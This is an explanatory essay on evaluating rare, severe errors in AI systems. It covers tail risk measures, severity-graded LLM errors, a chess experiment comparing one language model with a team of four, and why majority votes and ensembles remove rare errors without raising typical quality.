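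In the best-known kind of example for tail measures, the tail measure adds no new information on its own. It becomes informative when the system is compared with one whose losses are spread out. A program with a cost of 10 in every episode has the same mean of 10, but its CVaR is 10 instead of 100. The PointPush1 result above is close to the extreme case. With α = 0.1, CVaR can be at most ten times the mean, and the CVaR of 204 and mean of 20 are at that limit, allowing for rounding. Practically all of the cost therefore came from the worst tenth of episodes.

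Pass/fail scoring is where this matters most. Let the loss be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and let *p* be the failure rate. If *p* is below α, the worst share α of runs contains all the failures and is filled up with successes, so

CVaR(α) = (*p*·1 + (α − *p*)·0) / α = *p*/α.

If the failure rate *p* is above α, the worst fraction α of runs are all failures and CVaR is 1. With α = 0.1, failure rates of 2% and 4% give CVaRs of 0.2 and 0.4, while 15% and 30% both give 1. CVaR is therefore just the failure rate divided by α when failures are rare, and it does not distinguish between failure rates above α. The shortcut formula is even worse here. With a failure rate of 2%, VaR is 0, so every run is at or above it and the "tail mean" is 0.02, the plain average.

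Bourigault and colleagues prove a more general version for returns. If *X* is the return, *x*\* the highest possible return, and fewer than a share α of runs fall short of *x*\*, then

CVaR(α) = (E[*X*] − (1 − α)·*x*\*) / α.

Setting *x*\* = 1 and E[*X*] = 1 − *p* gives 1 − *p*/α, which is the same identity with the sign reversed. Their version allows failures of different sizes, so graded scoring doesn't help by itself if errors are rarer than α. This agrees with their experiments, in which a sampling plan designed for the tail did no better than one designed for the mean on financial questions with rare failures.

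An evaluator with pass/fail results should report the failure rate. A tail measure is more informative only if the evaluator grades how bad the failures are and chooses an α smaller than the share of cases with some loss. Chess meets both conditions at α = 0.1, because most players lose a few centipawns on many of their moves.

### Grading wrong answers like earthquakes

Most tests of factual knowledge count wrong answers, so a date off by a year weighs as much as an invented court ruling. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) graded errors by severity. It put 10,000 questions from eight subject areas to 21 open-weight language models (models that anyone can download), and other language models scored each answer from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5. A 1 is a minor imprecision, a 2 is an error such as the wrong year for a major event, a 3 is a wrong central claim, and a 4 is a largely invented answer.

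Wang summarises each model's errors with a formula from seismology, the Gutenberg–Richter relation. If *N* is the number of errors of severity *m* or more, then

log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *b*·*m*.

The slope *b* describes how fast errors thin out as they get more severe. With *b* = 1, there are ten times fewer errors for each extra point of severity, and with *b* = 0.5 only about three times fewer. A *small* slope therefore means a heavy tail. The estimate uses only errors at or above a cut-off severity, *m*₀:

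*b* = 0.434 / (mean severity of those errors − *m*₀ + 0.25).

So *b* is really the average severity above a cut-off, written upside down, which makes it a relative of CVaR.

Wang's main finding is that 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models had error rates less than five percentage points apart but slopes whose 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. This count uses what Wang calls human-consensus scores, and it falls to 31 with the language-model judges alone. The judges were often too harsh. In a manual check of 340 answers that they had graded 2, a third deserved 0 or 0.5. But it isn't very clear where the human-consensus scores came from. Wang describes three people rating 519 answers, while the consensus scores are said to cover 186,521. The count of 31 therefore seems safer to quote.

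The pair that Wang uses as the showcase is a poor example.

| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 58.7% | 58.6% |
| Slope *b* | 0.655 | 1.122 |
| Errors of severity 2.5 or more, per million questions | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| Severity 3 or more | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| Severity 3.5 or more | 501 | 752 |

DeepSeek made as many errors of severity 3 or more as Ministral, and fewer at the levels on either side, even though its slope implies a much heavier tail. This is probably because the software sets a separate cut-off for each model. In Wang's full results, it fitted DeepSeek's slope to all errors from 0.5 upwards, but Ministral's only to errors from 2.5 upwards. When Ministral's slope is also fitted from 0.5, it is 0.534, which would make Ministral's tail the heavier of the two.

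This problem weakens the example more than the general claim. When the same cut-off is used for all models, the judges' scores still separate 22 pairs of models at a cut-off of 1.5, 38 at 2 and 27 at 2.5, though only two at 3. The plain exceedance rate, which is how often a model's errors reach a given severity, distinguishes models better than the slope does. Wang compared how often matched models made errors of severity 3 or more, and found a significant difference in 58 pairs after correcting for the number of tests. The slope can also miss very large differences. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-Next-80B have almost the same slope (1.046 and 1.052), but Llama made errors of severity 3 or more about 16 times as often, despite a lower overall error rate. Some of that gap may come from the judging, since the second judge often failed to return a score for small models.

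Wang set pass marks for eight checks in advance and reports all the outcomes, which is to his credit. Four failed:

- Severe errors on hard questions should have been predictable from errors on easy ones. The predicted and actual rankings of the models correlated at 0.44, against a target of 0.75.
- At least 65% of the predicted counts should have been within a factor of 1.5 of the truth, and 19% were.
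- The ranking of models by slope should have survived a coarser severity scale. With five levels instead of nine, its correlation with the original ranking was 0.16.
- The ranking should also have survived a correction for harsh judging, and missed the target of 0.85 by 0.003.

A further check was expected to show no clear relation between a model's size and its slope, but Wang found one in the 14 dense models, which use all their parameters for every word they produce. The correlation was −0.56, meaning that larger models had heavier tails. But it becomes +0.84 with a fixed cut-off of 1.5 and +0.79 with one of 0.5. Wang argues that both results are true, because larger models make fewer small slips but a higher share of their errors are fabrications, and only the default cut-offs pick up the upper tail. This doesn't fit the largest dense model, Seed-OSS-36B, whose default slope is identical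 to the one fitted from 0.5 and so describes all its errors. The two models with the most errors of severity 3 or more were also among the smallest. These results give little reason to expect larger models to make more disastrous errors.

When the study's three raters sorted errors by type, 71% of the mildest errors were failures to recall a fact and none were fabrications, while 39% of the most severe were fabrications. This may be the study's most useful result, because if severe errors differ in kind from mild ones, a remedy for the typical error may not prevent the severe ones.

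### Success on every try

Because a language model's answers vary from try to try, a single try per question can't separate occasional errors from questions the model never gets right. With repeated tries, *pass@k* measures the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* tries succeeds, and *pass^k* measures the share on which all *k* succeed.

Suppose two systems each succeed on 90% of single tries. One has a 90% chance of solving every task, while the other always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

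| | Single try | At least one of 4 | All 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
| Fixed gaps | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Neither system is better on both measures. Retrying or taking a vote across runs might help the first system a lot but would not help the second. For someone who needs all four runs to succeed, though, the second is the better choice as long as the tasks are ones it can do.

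The estimate of pass^*k* for a task with *c* successes in *n* tries is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), the share of all possible selections of *k* tries that contain only successes. With six successes in eight tries and *k* = 4, this gives 15/70, or 21%. Raising the success rate of 75% to the fourth power instead gives 32%. That method overestimates pass^*k* on average because the 75% is itself an uncertain estimate.

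*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions, grouped in families of four closely related ones. The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The same five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, on family pass^4, which requires consistent success across repeated runs and related questions. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once in a family and succeeding consistently ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

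Independent errors would account for most of the fall from 97% to 86%. If each try has a 96% chance of success, four independent tries will all succeed 85% of the time. With a 98% chance, they will all succeed 92% of the time. These figures are close to the reported range. For the best models, then, the consistency score mainly restates the single-try score in a form that suits people who need several successes in a row. It also suggests that the errors are scattered, because errors concentrated in a few impossible families would have left the score nearer 97%. The same five models also succeeded at least once in every family, so no family was impossible for them.

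Kelly and colleagues chose the questions partly for their "shock value", meaning that a failure by a leading model would be surprising, so they aren't a sample of ordinary use. The pass^*k* metric also doesn't account for severity, so miscounting mugs and deleting a database would both make a run of *k* trials count as a failure.

### Averages that leave out the worst quarter

Some widely recommended statistics are designed to exclude the tail. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommended comparing learning methods by their *interquartile mean*, which is the mean of the scores that remain after dropping the lowest and highest quarters.

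Researchers in that field often train each method only a few times, so one extreme score can decide which method has the best mean. The median avoids this but ignores most of the data. The interquartile mean is a compromise that gives fairly stable results from few runs.

For the twenty chess moves, the interquartile mean drops the five smallest and five largest losses, including both blunders, and averages the remaining ten to get 21. The result would still be 21 if both blunders had lost the game immediately, or if all five of the worst moves had been blunders. A player could also eliminate every blunder without improving the figure. The interquartile mean is a sensible summary of typical performance, but it can't support any claim about safety.

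Agarwal and colleagues recommended using it alongside a plot that shows, for every possible score, the share of runs that scored higher. For losses, such a plot shows the exceedance rate at every threshold, so a reader can see the tail.

### Comparing whole distributions

These curves let evaluators compare two systems without choosing a threshold. System A has *first-order stochastic dominance* over system B if its exceedance rate is no higher than B's at any threshold and is lower at one or more. Everyone who prefers smaller losses should then choose A, whatever their attitude to risk.

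The condition is hard to meet, and the curves of real systems often cross. The curves of Steady and Erratic, the two invented systems with a mean loss of 100, also cross. Steady's loss exceeds 50 on every decision but never exceeds 200, while Erratic's loss exceeds both thresholds on two decisions out of ten.

*Second-order stochastic dominance* is easier to satisfy. A has it over B if

CVaR of A ≤ CVaR of B for every α from 0 to 1,

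again with a strict inequality somewhere. At α = 1 the tail includes every case, so the condition also covers the mean. Steady passes. Its CVaR is 120 against 510 for the worst tenth, 112 against 200 for the worst half, and 100 against 100 overall, and it is no higher than Erratic's at any level in between. Anyone averse to risk, in the sense that each further unit of loss is at least as bad as the one before, should choose Steady or be indifferent. People who would rather gamble on a perfect decision can still reasonably prefer Erratic.

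In *Risk Assessment and Statistical Significance in the Age of Foundation Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) applied both kinds of dominance to language models. They compared models by the whole distribution of their scores, including scores for toxicity and for departures from instructions. Where several scores mattered, they first combined them into one number per output. The method suits toxicity well because a model whose outputs are nearly all harmless can still produce a few very toxic ones that barely change its average.

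Strict dominance is rare in practice, so researchers also use relaxed versions that tolerate a small violation. Dror, Shlomov and Reichart (2019) proposed one for language tasks in *Deep Dominance*. Relaxed versions need care when evaluating catastrophic errors, because the small region where the preferred system does worse may be the tail.

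## An experiment in chess: one model against a team of four

A change to a system can affect its ordinary decisions and its disastrous ones by very different amounts. In *GAMBIT*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) report what looks like a clear example from chess. One language model played alone, then four copies of it played as a team against the same opponent. The team lost a third less per move on average, and most of that gain came from avoiding a few terrible moves. The study is mainly about teams with a deceptive member and how to detect it, but it also includes games in which every agent is honest.

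### How the games worked

The model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes as the company's most advanced model for complex tasks as of February 2026. The opponent was Stockfish 16, limited to an Elo rating of 2200, roughly that of a national-level player. Le Mercier and colleagues set this rating using the lone agent's games, so that the agent's typical game ended about even.

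The lone agent and the team each played 20 games. Each team game started from the same opening as the lone agent's corresponding game, drawn from a list of 1,884. The model alternated between White and Black. After the opening, each side made up to 20 moves, not counting forced ones, and then the game stopped. The main measure was Stockfish's evaluation of the final position from the model's side, capped at 1,000 centipawns in either direction.

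The players chose their moves from a list instead of coming up with their own. On each turn, Stockfish ranked its top 20 moves, and the software offered up to four of them, ranging from the best to a bad one, in random order. A player who picked at random from four would find the best move a quarter of the time. Centipawn loss was measured against the best candidate.

This set-up rules out illegal moves and anything outside Stockfish's top 20, so it probably makes chess a little safer than usual. Still, the worst-ranked candidates that players chose lost a median of 514 centipawns, and a program that picked at random usually ended in a hopeless position, even against a much weaker engine rated 1320.

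The lone agent made each decision in one *call*, a single request to the model, with Gemini's thinking set to medium. The team needed twelve calls, with thinking set to low:

1. Each of the four agents analyses one candidate, grades it on a five-step scale from terrible to good, and gives reasons.
2. Each agent reads all four analyses, sees the exact position that each candidate would lead to, and recommends a move.
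3. Each agent votes for a first and a second choice. If the second choices do not settle a tie, the software picks at random.

In one game, an agent named Bastien abandoned a rook move after reading the other agents' analyses, because the move would have lost the rook to a pawn. Discussion changed the leading candidate from the first phase in 72 of the team's 314 turns, and the new choice was better in 46 of those. The final vote mattered much less, departing from the majority recommendation in only about 2% of turns.

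### Better results without better typical moves

| | One agent | Team of four |
|---|---|---|
| Median final score | 0 | +198 |
| Mean final score | −8 | +271 |
| Mean loss per move | 31.5 | 20.7 |
| Moves losing more than 200 | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Moves losing 400 or more | 9 | 0 |
| Best candidate chosen | 71.0% | 65.2% |

Scores and losses are in centipawns, and the percentages are averages over games. The team typically finished about two pawns ahead, which the Lichess formula converts to a 67% chance of winning, compared with 50% for the lone agent. The lone agent's final scores had a standard deviation of 576, so many of its games ended with one side far ahead. Stockfish's documentation says that an evaluation of 0 also means a draw is almost certain, but that is based on games between equally strong engines and doesn't describe the lone agent's games well.

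The arithmetic shows how much of the lone agent's mean loss came from its nine blunders (losses of 400 or more). It made 400 moves, the most that 20 games of 20 moves allow, so its total loss was 400 × 31.5 = 12,600. The blunders account for at least 9 × 400 = 3,600 of this, which is 9.0 centipawns per move. The other 391 moves therefore had a mean loss of at most

(12,600 − 3,600) / 391 ≈ 23.0.

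The team's mean was 20.7, with no blunders to take out. Removing nine moves thus closes at least 8.5 of the 10.8 centipawns between the two players. The true share is probably higher, because some of the blunders presumably lost more than 400:

| Average loss of the nine blunders | Their share of the mean of 31.5 | Mean of the other 391 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 9.0 | 23.0 |
| 500 | 11.3 | 20.7 |
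| 600 | 13.5 | 18.4 |

The lone agent's remaining moves were exactly as good as the team's if the blunders averaged 500, and better if the blunders averaged more. An average of about 500 is plausible, since the median for worst-ranked moves was 514.

The pattern for moderately bad moves is less clear. A rate of 4.0% means the lone agent made 16 moves that lost more than 200 centipawns, seven of which lost less than 400. The team made at most three moves in that 200–400 range. That is an improvement, but the numbers are too small to conclude much from about errors of this size.

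The team also chose the best candidate less often, but its mean loss was still lower because near-misses add much less to the mean than blunders do. Players lost a median of 32 centipawns when they picked from the second tier of candidates, which Le Mercier and colleagues call "decent". Doing so on an extra 5.8% of moves would add about 2 centipawns to the mean, compared with 9 or more from the blunders.

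### Six very short games

The difference in best-move rates depends heavily on the averaging method, as with centipawn loss earlier. The team's rate is 65.2% when each game counts equally, but 69.1% when all its moves are pooled, only two points below the lone agent's. The lone agent's rate is the same by both methods because all its games had the same length.

Only 14 of the team's 20 games reached the twentieth move. Those games account for 280 of the team's 314 moves, and the other six account for the remaining 34, an average of fewer than six each. The six short games therefore contribute 11% of the team's moves but carry 30% of the weight in the average over games, which counts each game equally. If the short games were about equally long, the averages over moves and over games together imply that the team chose the best candidate about 51% of the time in the short games and 71% in the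 full-length ones. The rate in the full-length games matches the lone agent's.

So the team probably wasn't worse at finding the best move. A low rate in the short games would not be surprising because several moves are often nearly equal soon after the opening, and missing the top one by a few centipawns does no harm. The team's typical move seems to have been no better than the lone agent's.

The short games also make the final scores harder to interpret. A short game could be a checkmate after six moves, which is a very good result, a draw by repetition, which is not, or a technical interruption, which wouldn't be evidence of good or bad play. Move counts alone aren't enough to tell which occurred. However, playing fewer moves does not explain why the team made no blunders, since at the lone agent's rate of nine in 400, it would have made about seven in its 314 moves. The team's true rate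 could still be somewhat above zero.

The number of severe errors also depends on the definition. If a severe error is a move that loses at least 400 centipawns, the lone agent made nine and the team made none. If it is a choice of the worst-ranked candidate, the lone agent made six and the team made one, which lost less than 400 centipawns. At least three of the lone agent's nine blunders were therefore not the worst-ranked option, and presumably came in positions where the best move was much better than the rest. Both definitions favour the team, but six to one is less impressive than nine to zero, especially when one or two moves could change the ratio.

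### Twelve calls against one

The team used roughly 17,700 *tokens* (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) per move, about eleven times the lone agent's 1,600, and took 137 seconds instead of 56. Much of the extra text was instructions and analyses that the agents read from one another, but about 4,200 of the team's tokens were thinking. Even if all 1,600 of the lone agent's tokens had been thinking, the team would have done more than two and a half times as much.

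Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, argues that comparing a team with a single answer mixes up the effect of discussion with the effect of extra attempts. In a reanalysis of earlier results on 14 combinations of models and tests, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a team of five that debated was right 71.5% of the time. But a majority vote over the five agents' first answers, taken before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time and used less computation than the debate.

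The same problem affected many of the nine published studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined. A team beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the other side could also combine several answers. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for questions that require several linked steps. With equal thinking budgets, single agents matched or beat teams in three model families.

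This concern is more pressing in chess because all four agents see the same board. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that discussion cannot add information about the right answer when every member already has the same information. Discussion can still help, since a model rarely works out everything its information implies, but extra thinking or attempts by one agent might help as much. However, the studies behind these figures measured average accuracy, so discussion could be better than a plain vote at catching rare disasters, even if it isn't better on average.

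Two more players would have made the chess result easier to interpret. One would take a plain vote over about eleven independent answers, which would use about as much computation as the team. The other would be a lone agent told to grade all the candidates before choosing. In the team's first phase, the agents gave the worst-ranked candidates an average grade of 1.29 out of 5 and the best-ranked ones 4.34, so the model usually recognizes a terrible move when told to examine it. Some of the lone agent's blunders may have come from not examining the candidates carefully enough, and instructions to grade them might prevent those blunders with much less computation than a team.

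The team's second phase also supplies the exact position after each candidate move. Language models often lose track of where the pieces are, so part of the benefit could come from this aid rather than from having four agents. The thinking settings also differed, but the lone agent had the higher setting for its one call, so the settings alone are unlikely to explain the team's better result.

Stopping after 20 moves leaves out most endgames, which may be an important part of the model's play. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that the slightly older Gemini 3 Pro built its advantage over other language models gradually and was almost certain to win by the end of most games. An experiment that ends in the middlegame can't show whether a team helps later in the game, or whether an early blunder would still have decided the result.

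### Other models and one weak member

Nearly all the evidence comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ranked second of 162 models at its release but is now joint 42nd of 248, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, a profile by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. Gemini solves 51% of a set of chess puzzles, while the best model solves 83%. A stronger player that seldom blunders has less to gain from a team that catches blunders.

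Le Mercier and colleagues tried eight model configurations, and only two played competently. The second was a reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.1, which played against the weaker engine, rated 1320. Its median final score was +30 centipawns alone and +40 as a team. The lone agent's scores had a standard deviation of 753, so the 10-centipawn difference is negligible.

The version of Grok without reasoning had a median score of −1,000 both alone and as a team, the same as random choice. Because −1,000 is the lowest possible score, some improvement could have gone unmeasured, but playing as a team clearly did not make the model competent. These medians also don't show whether either Grok team blundered less often.

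In another 20 games, the weak version of Grok replaced one of the four Gemini agents, chosen at random each turn. Grok was honest but played at close to random level. The mixed team had a median final score of +91, about halfway between the scores of the lone agent and the full team. It lost more than 200 centipawns on 2.0% of its moves, compared with 4.0% for the lone agent and 0.8% for the full team.

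The result is roughly what we would expect if three competent agents can usually outvote a weak one. The weak agent could still do some damage, because it wrote one of the four analyses that everyone else read. For example, it called a quiet pawn move a catastrophic blunder, saying it left a knight undefended. But it's uncertain whether the weak agent caused the whole drop from +198 to +91, since a team of four competent agents later did no better.

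### The team's second run

In September 2026, Le Mercier and colleagues had four honest Gemini agents play from the same 20 openings again. The first two phases were unchanged. Before the final vote, each agent also received a short report on how trustworthy its teammates were.

| | One agent | Team, first run | Team, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 400 | 314 | 398 |
| Median final score | 0 | +198 | +93 |
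| Mean final score | −8 | +271 | +4 |
| Mean loss per move | 31.5 | 20.7 | 37.9 |
| Moves losing more than 200 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 5.3% |
| Worst-ranked moves | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Best candidate chosen | 71.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |

The second team had a higher mean loss than the lone agent and made more severe errors. Its median final score was still better, at +93, but its mean final score was close to zero. This combination of a good median and a bad tail is the reverse of what one would expect from the first run.

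The added report came too late to explain most of the worst-ranked moves. By the end of the second phase, before any agent had seen the report, the majority already recommended the worst-ranked candidate in eight of 398 turns, compared with two of 314 in the first run. Le Mercier and colleagues also ran a version in which the agents were warned from the start that one of them might be dishonest and later received the same report. That team made eight worst-ranked moves. Of the 17 worst-ranked moves in the two sets of games with the report, 16 already had majority support before it appeared.

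Le Mercier and colleagues interpret the first run as showing that the team eliminated tail risk. They explain that every candidate goes through four rounds of thinking and a review by the other agents, so one agent's blind spot is not enough to determine the vote. The second team had the same safeguards and still made nine worst-ranked moves. Across both runs, the teams made ten such moves in 712, or 1.4%, while the lone agent made six in 400, or 1.5%. The teams' mean loss was 30.3 centipawns per move, almost the same as the lone agent's 31.5.

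One reason not to treat the two runs as a single sample is that the report changed how agents voted. Another is that Google may have altered the model between the runs, although the agents graded the worst-ranked candidates just as harshly in both. But luck may well explain much of the first team's clean record, because a handful of moves is enough to produce such a record.

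## Why a vote removes rare errors and may not raise average quality

Luck aside, there is a mathematical reason to expect a vote to remove rare errors. Suppose three voters choose between a right and a wrong option. Each is wrong with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, meaning that one voter's error makes another's neither more nor less likely. The majority is wrong if exactly two voters are wrong, which can happen in three ways with probability *p*²(1 − *p*) each, or if all three are, which has probability *p*³. Adding these up gives

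P(majority wrong) = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

For small *p* this is close to 3*p*², so the fraction of errors that remain after the vote is only about 3*p*. The vote removes a larger share of the errors when they are rarer.

| One voter wrong | Majority of three wrong | Majority of five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
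| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |

When each voter has an error rate of 1%, a majority vote of three makes about 34 times fewer errors than a single voter. At 30%, the vote removes only a little over a quarter of the errors, and above 50% it adds errors.

These numbers reflect two effects, which *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls rescues and regressions. A *rescue* replaces a wrong answer with a right one, and a *regression* replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The paper applies these terms to methods that overrule a vote, but they also fit a vote that overrules one of its members. The vote rescues a voter when that voter is wrong and the other two are right, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*)². It causes a regression when the voter is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability (1 − *p*)*p*². The ratio of rescues to regressions is therefore (1 − *p*)/*p*,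 which is 99 to 1 at an error rate of 1%, 3 to 2 at 40%, and 2 to 3 at 60%.

### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states that if voters are right independently of one another, each with the same probability above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. List and Goodin's *Epistemic Democracy* (2001) notes that the theorem also works in reverse, so a larger group is more reliably wrong if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

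The restriction to odd numbers matters for small groups. If a coin toss settles two–two ties, adding a fourth voter to a group of three leaves the error rate at exactly 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

A more important restriction is that *p* has to describe the individual case, not an average over many cases. In an invented example, a tenth of the cases contain a trap, and each voter errs 70% of the time on those and 2% of the time on the rest. A single voter is then wrong on 8.8% of all cases. Three voters reduce this to 7.9%, but with five it rises again to 8.4%. A huge group would be wrong on 10%, because its majority would be wrong on every case with a trap and right on all the others.

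The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the theorem that allows for such misleading cases. Larger groups still do better in this version, provided that a voter's chance of being right exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. The trap example breaks this condition. Even when the condition holds, the group's reliability levels off at the share of cases that aren't misleading, with cases where voters have exactly an even chance of being right counted as half.

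In practice, the gain from three voters can be much smaller than the formula predicts. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three classifiers that sort the speakers at city council meetings. The classifiers were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time, and their majority vote 87.7%. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right 94.3% of the time. The paper describes its result as consistent with Condorcet's theorem under weak correlation, but the correlation seems stronger than that, since the vote beat the best classifier by only 1 point instead of the 7.6 expected with independent errors. All three classifiers run on the same underlying model, which probably helps explain why they often err together.

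A majority vote is also not always the right rule when one kind of error is much worse than the other. Suppose three independent monitors each miss 10% of dangerous infections and raise a false alarm for 5% of healthy patients. Requiring two of them to agree before an alarm sounds reduces both error rates, to 2.8% and 0.7%. Letting any one monitor sound the alarm reduces missed infections to 0.1% but raises false alarms to 14%.

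### More than two options

With several options, a group can be reliable even if each voter is usually wrong, because the wrong votes are split among the other options. List and Goodin proved that the right option is the most likely winner of a plurality vote if each voter is more likely to choose it than any single wrong option. As the number of voters grows, its chance of winning approaches certainty. In one of their examples with five options, each voter picks the right one with probability 35% and the wrong ones with probabilities of 20%, 15%, 15% and 15%. The right option wins 51% of the time with 11 voters, 88% with 51 voters and 97% with 101 voters.

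However, a vote strengthens the most common answer whether or not it is right. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains this for language models that answer a question many times and keep the most frequent answer. If the model's most common answer is wrong, the accuracy of the vote on that question falls to zero as the number of samples grows, even though at least one sample eventually becomes almost certain to be right.

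*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that for small language models, voting backfired on most of the hard science problems tested, meaning that a vote among 64 samples was expected to do worse than a single sample. Two warning signs that take little compute, the level of agreement among a few samples and the model's uncertainty about its next word, failed to identify in advance which problems to vote on. Giving more weight to confident answers doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared seven weighting methods with a plain vote in 280 combinations of method, model and dataset, and found no reliable improvement in any.

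### An illustration with three kinds of move

A vote can remove blunders and still find the best move less often than a single voter does. As an invented example, suppose that in every position three voters each independently pick the best move with probability 40%, a decent move with probability 55% and a blunder with probability 5%. A move with two or more votes wins, and if all three voters disagree, one of their moves is chosen at random.

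All three disagree with probability 6 × 0.40 × 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.066, and each move wins a third of those ties, or 0.022. The chances of winning are therefore

best move: 0.40³ + 3 × 0.40² × 0.60 + 0.022 = 0.374

decent move: 0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 + 0.022 = 0.597

blunder: 0.05³ + 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.022 = 0.029.

Blunders fall from 5% to about 3%, and the best move drops from 40% to 37%, the same directions as in the first run of the chess team. To see the effect on average quality, let a decent move lose 30 centipawns and a blunder 500:

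| Voters | Best move | Decent move | Blunder | Mean loss | CVaR, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 55.0% | 5.0% | 41.5 | 265 |
| 3 | 37.4% | 59.7% | 2.9% | 32.5 | 167 |
| 5 | 35.7% | 63.4% | 0.9% | 23.5 | 72 |
| 11 | 30.2% | 69.7% | 0.05% | 21.1 | 32 |
| Very many | 0% | 100% | 0% | 30 | 30 |

The median loss is 30 in every row, so the typical move never improves. The mean loss falls at first, but only because the blunders disappear. Once they are gone, further votes only replace best moves with decent ones, and the mean rises back to 30. With three voters, the mean falls only if a blunder loses more than about 2.3 times as much as a decent move, which is nearly always true in chess. In a field where the worst common error is only twice as bad as an ordinary answer, the same vote would make the average slightly worse.

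Most of the remaining blunders come from breaking ties at random. With three voters, the blunder rate is 2.9%, and three-way ties that go to the blunder account for 2.2 points of it. If a fourth voter breaks three-way ties instead, the rate falls to 1.1%.

The illustration holds only if the voters err independently in each position and the blunder is an uncommon choice in that position, not just on average across positions. If every voter makes the same blunder in one position in twenty and none blunders in the others, each voter still blunders 5% of the time, but the vote removes none of those blunders.

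Voting reduces the share of best moves only when the decent move is more popular. If voters picked the best move 55% of the time and the decent one 40%, the vote would find the best move 59.7% of the time and also blunder less. So there is no general trade-off between safety and quality. Voting improves both when a player's most common choice is the best move. If that choice is merely decent, voting makes the player choose it more often.

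### Averaging numbers instead of counting votes

Many systems predict a number, such as a price or the probability that a mole is cancerous, and an ensemble of them can average its members' predictions. Averaging comes with a guarantee that doesn't need independent errors, but it only holds for *convex* losses. A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. The absolute error and the squared error are both convex. For a convex loss *L* and predictions *y*₁ to *y*ₖ,

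*L*(average of the predictions) ≤ average of *L*(*y*₁), …, *L*(*y*ₖ).

Suppose the true value is 100 and the three members of an ensemble predict 90, 105 and 150. Their squared errors are 100, 25 and 2,500, which average 875. The average prediction is 115, with a squared error of 225. The ensemble's squared error is lower than the average for its members, but higher than that of its best member.

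The inequality holds on every case, so it also limits the tail. Among *n* cases, let *S* be the α·*n* cases on which the ensemble's losses are largest.

1. The ensemble's CVaR is its mean loss over *S*, by definition.
2. On each case in *S*, the ensemble's loss is at most the average of its members' losses. Its mean loss over *S* is therefore at most the average of the members' mean losses over *S*.
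3. No member's mean loss over *S* can be higher than its mean loss over its own worst α·*n* cases, which is that member's CVaR.

The ensemble's CVaR is therefore at most the average of its members' CVaRs, for every α. Setting α = 1 gives the same result for the mean. If all members make identical predictions, the two sides are equal and averaging has no effect.

The guarantee doesn't extend to exceedance rates. If two members are each off by 30 on one of ten cases, a different case for each, and exactly right on the rest, their average is off by 15 on both of those cases. The CVaR for the worst tenth falls from 30 to 15, but the share of cases with an error above 10 doubles from 10% to 20%. An evaluator who counts errors above a low threshold would therefore rate the ensemble worse than its members, even though its CVaR is better.

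A larger ensemble is also at least as good on average as a smaller one if the loss is convex and the members are interchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. In *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, Mattei and Garreau (2023) trace this result to the 1960s and show why interchangeability matters. If an ensemble has two independent members and the third is a copy of the first, the average of all three is no better than the average of the first two, and usually worse, because the copied member has twice the weight.

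For other losses, Mattei and Garreau found that the effect of adding members depends on the shape of the loss around the average prediction of a very large ensemble. If the loss is convex there, the ensemble eventually keeps improving as it grows, and if it is concave, the ensemble eventually keeps getting worse. Right-or-wrong scoring behaves similarly under some technical conditions. Larger ensembles do better if the answer they settle on is right and worse if it is wrong, much as in the jury theorem.

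They tested this on 443 images of skin lesions, using an ensemble to classify each as melanoma or a harmless growth. Its members were copies of one neural network with different random parts switched off. The ensemble's overall accuracy showed no clear trend as it grew, because accuracy rose on the images that the full ensemble got right and fell on the others. The *cross-entropy*, however, fell steadily. This convex loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the true answer, so it is very large for confident errors. If one member gives the truth a probability of 50% and another only 1%, their losses are 0.69 and 4.61, with an average of 2.65. Their average prediction of 25.5% has a loss of only 1.37. Mattei observes more generally, in the lecture slides *Ensembles in machine learning*, that ensembles of neural networks do extremely well on measures like cross-entropy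 but are less impressive on accuracy. This pattern is what we would expect if the main benefit of ensembles is to tone down confident errors.

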